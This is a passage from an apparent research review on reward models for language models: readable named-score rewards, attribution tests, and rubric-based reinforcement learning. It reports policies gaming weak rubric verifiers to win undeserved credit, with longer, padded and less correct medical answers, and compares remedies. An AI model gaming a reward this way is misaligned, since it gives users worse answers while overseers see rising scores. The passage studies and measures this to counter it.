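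### Newer measurements of the cost

The clearest performance loss appears in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which studies the preference data directly. The researchers described the differences between paired responses with only 32 sparse features per dataset, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model named the features, and the researchers kept a name only if a second model, given just the name, could tell which response had more of the feature. A weighted sum of the features predicted the rater's choice.

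Movva and colleagues measured success with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Averaged over the datasets, the nameable features reached 0.672 and an opaque reward model reached 0.766. The features came from text embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise each response, and kept 84 per cent of the embeddings' advantage over guessing. This implies that the embeddings scored roughly 0.705, so about two thirds of the gap comes from using embeddings and the rest from reducing them to nameable features. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because embeddings probably don't record whether an answer is right.

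The readable version also helped reveal flaws in the preference data. Among users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, a refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often in favour of a toxic answer. Correcting the labels of such pairs improved the safety score of a model trained on them by 37 per cent without reducing its overall performance. The weights also differed between datasets. Reddit users liked jokes and slang, for example, while the raters behind two other datasets did not. A reward model trained on a mixture of such data learns an average of these preferences, which may not match anyone's.

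A November 2026 model allows a fairer test of what separate named scores cost. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, use just five qualities: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. Two large language models rated 20,000 responses on each quality. Five linear probes then learned to predict the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, from the internal numbers of a frozen reward model. The final reward is their plain average:

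$$R = \tfrac{1}{5}(s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4+s_5)$$

For comparison, the researchers trained one probe on the same internal numbers to predict the average of the five ratings directly. They also tested the original reward model, which had learned from about 95,000 pairs. The figures are accuracies averaged over four benchmarks.

| Reward | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five named scores | 66.0 | 68.1 |
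| One score trained on the averaged ratings | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| Original reward model, trained on pairs | 61.3 | 62.5 |

Splitting the reward into named scores therefore did not reduce performance and may have improved it slightly. The larger gain over the original reward model probably comes from the ratings, which contain knowledge from two much stronger models. In a comparison on RewardBench 2 alone, the larger ProbeRM scored 69.5, the opaque Skywork model 71.5, and ArmoRM 65.4. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports competitive results for a similar design that judges responses about images.

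Language models also make it much easier to rate every response on a list of qualities, which weakens the old argument for relying on pairs alone. But the five qualities came from only 70 pairs of general conversations, so the list may leave out qualities that matter in code or medicine.

### Does a large weight mean a large influence?

In the last step, the weight on a quality determines how much a change in its score changes the reward. Raising response B's correctness score from 0.4 to 0.9 while leaving the other scores alone raises the reward by 2.0 × 0.5 = 1. But a change in the response itself rarely affects only one quality. The ten qualities of Laguna and colleagues include correctness, truthfulness and honesty, and a false statement would probably lower all three. The weight on correctness then understates how much being correct matters, as with overlapping chess terms.

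Nadaf studied a related question in two reward models, Skywork 8B and ArmoRM. Both have 32 layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes it further. The final list h is the sum of the contributions from these 64 components and the input. Linear attribution multiplies each contribution by the reward weights, which divides the score exactly among the components and the input.

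He then measured the causal importance of each of the 64 components. While the model processed the preferred response, he replaced one component's output with its output for the rejected response, ran the rest of the network, and recorded how much the score changed. He compared the resulting ranking of components with the one from attribution. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that attribution puts the components in the right order, and 0 would mean that it is uninformative about their order.

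On Skywork, the correlations were −0.445 for the helpfulness pair, −0.255 for correctness and −0.067 for safety, with a mean of −0.256. On ArmoRM, they were −0.282, 0.125 and 0.075, with a mean of −0.027. In the Skywork helpfulness pair, attribution assigned the largest contribution, 5.6 points, to the last layer's MLP, but replacing that MLP's output had almost no effect on the score. Replacing the output of the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30 points.

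Much of this is expected. Suppose an early component detects that a response is a refusal, and a late one subtracts 5 points in response. Attribution assigns all 5 points to the late component, although removing either one would remove the penalty. Nadaf adds that some components are redundant, so others compensate when they are removed. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only a normalisation step and the reward weights come after it. If its 5.6 points were part of the gap between the two responses, replacing its output should have removed a similar amount. The normalisation, or the way the test aligned two responses of different lengths, may therefore have affected the results.

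The finding also rests on only three pairs of responses, each tested on both models, and Nadaf acknowledges that each correlation comes from a single pair. The evidence is enough to show that attribution can be badly misleading about components, but not to show how often this happens.

The finding has little bearing on the weights given to named qualities. The 64 components are unnamed parts of a network, and the test of ArmoRM used the plain average of its 19 objectives instead of the prompt-dependent weights. No further layers separate a named quality from the reward, so attribution and intervention must agree at that step. The finding does apply to the network that turns text into a number labeled "honesty". A reader who knows the weight on honesty still doesn't know which words in the response raised that number.

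Editing the responses is a more direct way to test explanations of a reward model's preferences. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o why three opaque reward models had preferred one response to another. They tested each proposed reason by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35 to 38 per cent of the reasons moved the score in the expected direction both times. A model trained on the outcomes of such tests did better, but only 38 to 48 per cent of its reasons passed. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some of the failures, but plausible explanations of a reward are evidently often wrong.

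ProbeRM's developers ran a similar test on their named scores. A language model damaged 200 good responses in one quality at a time, and people checked the edits. In each of the five sets, the score for the damaged quality fell the most on average, which is good evidence that the names broadly fit. But the sizes of the drops differed greatly. Damaging clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.93 points and the compliance score by 0.86. Damaging accuracy lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15, and in 24 of the 200 cases that score went up.

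The total reward therefore fell by at most 0.15 on average when a response became less accurate. When a response became less clear, the reward fell by about 0.36 if the other three scores stayed the same. The factual errors may have been less serious than the unclear writing. If they were not, a clear but wrong answer could score higher than a correct but unclear one, even though the formula weights accuracy and clarity equally.

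## Does a readable score survive a policy trained to maximise it?

A reward model can rank existing answers well and still fail as a training target, because training produces answers unlike those it was tested on. Many developers now train language models on rubrics, lists of written criteria, partly in the hope that an explicit list is harder to game than an opaque score. In experiments with medical and scientific questions, the rubric score kept rising after scores from stronger judges had stopped improving, and in some runs it rose while the answers got worse. The written criteria helped researchers trace the undeserved points to their source but did not prevent the policy from gaining them.

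### How a rubric becomes a reward

ProbeRM scores every answer on the same five qualities, whereas a rubric usually has its own criteria for each prompt. Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ. A second language model, the verifier, reads the answer and decides whether it meets the criterion (vᵢ = 1) or not (vᵢ = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

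Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give an example about a girl with chills, double vision and a history of pain at the inner corner of the eye. The likely diagnosis is a blood clot in a large vein behind the eye. Their rubric has twelve criteria with a total weight of 27:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, medical emergency, antibiotics and six others | 22 | 22 | 22 |
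| Urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other nerves that the clot may affect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Advice to seek care | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 25 | 22 |

The rewards are 25/27 = 0.93 and 22/27 = 0.81. An earlier version of the rubric lacked the criteria for imaging and other nerves, and both answers scored 18/20. The usual training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely, so it can't learn anything when all the answers score the same.

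Some rubrics also list faults. An answer then earns the weight of a fault by avoiding it.

### Two verifiers and a stronger panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier in one run and the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in another, keeping all other settings the same.

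A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria and 75.8 per cent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1 per cent in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers collected answers to 300 test prompts. They looked at the criteria that the training verifier accepted now but had rejected at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

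$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

N is 1 for a newly credited criterion, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the verifier newly credits criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects only the first, the rate is 3/6, or 50 per cent.

| Field | Training verifier | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
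| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 19–28% |

Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical verifier, models of 14 and 32 billion parameters also began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy is exploiting the verifier more. When a policy stops improving, it earns fewer deserved new credits, so random verifier errors make up a larger share of the new credits. But an outside test also suggests exploitation. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450, when the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.316. The weak verifier therefore led to some loss of real quality,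 although the policy still scored higher than it had at the start.

The strong verifier's rates of 15 to 28 per cent may partly reflect errors by the panel. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with human experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as closely as the panel members did.

### How verifiers go wrong

Because each undeserved credit is tied to a written criterion, the researchers could sort the errors by type. GPT-5.4 described the error in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model classified the descriptions. The examples in the table are invented and use the criterion "says that urgent imaging is required to confirm the diagnosis".

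| Error | Share | What a verifier might wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The answer recommends imaging but doesn't say it is urgent |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer says doctors must confirm the diagnosis quickly |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer recommends urgent blood tests |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both verifiers and hardly changed during training.

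Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether credit for a criterion depends on the content it requires. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, the rates were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content lowered the rate by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements did.

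### When the list leaves out what matters

A better verifier did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

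| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same three judges gave both sets of preferences, so the reversal comes mainly from what they were looking for. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Only 8.6 per cent rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent, for the second.

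The answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for including content tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The extra errors therefore seem to come mostly from making more claims. These are correlations, and each configuration had only one training run.

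The judges without the rubric were not completely neutral either, because their instructions amounted to a short rubric with different priorities. The instructions named five qualities, including conciseness, and told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The direction of the result is credible, but its size depends on the prompts and probably on the judges' instructions.

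A bottleneck model is less accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete. An incomplete rubric can do more damage, because training pushes the policy towards what the rubric contains at the expense of what it omits.

### Cheap criteria and the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal but traced much of it to how the reward adds up the criteria. In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds the same amount to the score whether or not the rest of the answer is good. Correctly telling a patient to call an ambulance may score the same as a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce.

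The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The doctors' criteria test whether the answer gets the main decision right for that user. To the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that prompt. One required the answer not to bury the referral to a doctor in text.

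The researchers then grouped the same criteria, keeping their wording, and gave an answer credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. Suppose a group contains one vital decision and three easy additions, all equally weighted. An answer with only the additions scores 0.75 under the weighted sum and 0 under the grouped rule. The table shows how different rewards affected the score on the doctors' criteria.

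| Training reward | Score on the doctors' criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the verifier | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions that void them | 36.8 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but barely helped, so length alone does not explain the fall. The medical questions themselves were not the problem either, because ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same collection raised the score to 66.3. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss in medicine, but grouping the original criteria in science recovered at most 3.2 points, so this explanation fits medicine better.

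The weighted sum is the easiest of these rewards to break into parts, but it performed worst. A single overall score from the verifier gives a reader no breakdown, yet it worked as well as the best grouped version. Stockfish's programmers faced a similar choice in scoring king danger. They gave up fixed values for individual threats because threats to a king reinforce one another.

### What reading the criteria can fix

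Readability helps most when the verifier misjudges a criterion, because anyone can compare the criterion with the answer and spot the error. The fix is often clear too, such as replacing "mentions imaging" with "says that imaging is urgent", or splitting a compound requirement in two. Under a weighted sum, though, splitting a requirement lets an answer earn points for the easier half alone.

Reading a rubric is less helpful for finding qualities it omits, because the reader has to think of what is missing. Even so, anyone who added up the weights before training could have noticed that over 90 per cent of them rewarded adding material. A designer could respond by penalising padding, but listing every way a medical answer can mislead is much harder.

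Engineers can also test for bad incentives before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. The same test would work on an opaque reward model, but with a rubric engineers can then find the criteria responsible and rewrite or regroup them.

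Developers can also use written criteria to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the policy's instructions, generated answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became under the policy when the rubric was removed. This gap shrank as the policy learned to meet the criteria unaided. Its course closely matched the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it stopped shrinking at about the time when further training stopped helping. The training verifier's own score kept rising, so it did not show when to stop. This method would not work with an opaque score, which has no text to put into the instructions.

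### Remedies tried in 2026

The simplest remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reduced rubric for all answers to a prompt, so that their scores remain comparable. Suppose two answers each score 4 points above the group's average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, the first lead becomes either 4 or 0, while the second falls to between 1 and 3 in seven cases out of eight. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer. *Rubric Dropout* presents this as an intuition, since its experiments do not establish why the method works.

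GPT-4o-mini was the verifier during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, was used to track the models' progress. For the 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The score still fell, but more slowly. In science it dropped 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were left out.

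Leaving out similar criteria together worked better still. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a half chance of being left out independently, all three are left out only one time in eight. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the medical score to 27.0. These may be the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

Fan and Yoon instead changed the rubric during training. Their verifier gives separate scores for whether an answer satisfies a criterion, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, and only the lowest of the three counts. Between stages of training, a language model rewrites unclear criteria, and the weights shift towards requirements that the policy often misses. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with ordinary GRPO and a fixed verifier. On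 the hardest HealthBench conversations, the gain was 2.5 to 3.2 points. But much of the PubMedQA gain may not require a changing rubric, since newer versions of the training algorithm with a fixed verifier came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of the full method.

A changing rubric also makes the reward harder to read. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on the final rubric alone, it scored 9.0 on the hard HealthBench conversations, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model and 13.0 for the full method. Because the final rubric had very little effect on its own, a reader who wants to know what shaped the policy would have to follow the whole series.

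A third remedy takes part of the verdict away from the language model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which concerns questions about images, the model only extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number. An ordinary program then compares it with the correct value, which the model never sees. The researchers wrote deliberately bad answers to test this check:

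| Bad answer | Undeserved credit without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| Wrong but plausible | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Written to fool the verifier | 21.2% | 18.0% |

Most of the undeserved credit remained. Policies trained with the full system averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more on 15 benchmarks than policies rewarded only for the final answer. The full system also made other changes, such as giving no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion. A program could check about 61 per cent of the criteria used to test the verifier. The share would probably be much lower for medical advice, where few criteria reduce to a single value.

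None of these checks adds a quality that the rubric's writer forgot. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that existing remedies don't fix the defects in rubrics, and proposes fixing them before training begins.

### Rubrics against opaque reward models

Some researchers see rubrics as clearly better than opaque rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that a single score is structurally inadequate for training modern language models because it merges separate qualities. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports consistent improvements in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from checklist feedback and mixed results from other kinds of AI feedback. This evidence does not show which kind of reward stays reliable longer under heavy optimisation.

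Zhang and colleagues provide the closest comparison. They trained the same policy with the same GRPO settings, using either medical rubrics or opaque reward models trained on pairs of answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque, pairs written by the untrained policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
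| Opaque, with added pairs from a stronger model | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with strong, varied answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The refined rubrics beat the opaque models, but the plain rubrics did no better than them. The refined rubrics had an advantage because GPT-4.1 improved them by comparing answers from 16 leading models. The opaque models learned from about 5,000 pairs of each kind, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other teams have trained successful opaque models on up to 20 million examples. The comparison suggests that rubrics make better use of a small amount of data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of readability.

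The researchers explain the benefit of refinement by the way optimisation concentrates on the highest scores. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model π₀, the best policy for a reward r is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an answer scoring 1.0 over one scoring 0.5 by e⁵, or about 148. Errors in scoring the best answers therefore matter far more than errors in scoring poor ones. Plain rubrics were less accurate on better answers. They picked the answer GPT-4.1 preferred in 66.2 per cent of pairs from the untrained model but only 40.3 per cent of pairs from a stronger one, counting ties as errors. Refining the rubrics raised the second figure to between 42 and 49 per cent.

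In longer runs, policies trained on plain rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined much later. The researchers did not train policies on the opaque reward models for this long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall with opaque reward models in 2023, but with different models and tasks. None of these studies compares a policy trained on a rubric with one trained on an opaque reward model built from the same judgements, using independent judges to follow both until they decline. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether a readable score takes more optimisation to break or is just easier to diagnose when it does.
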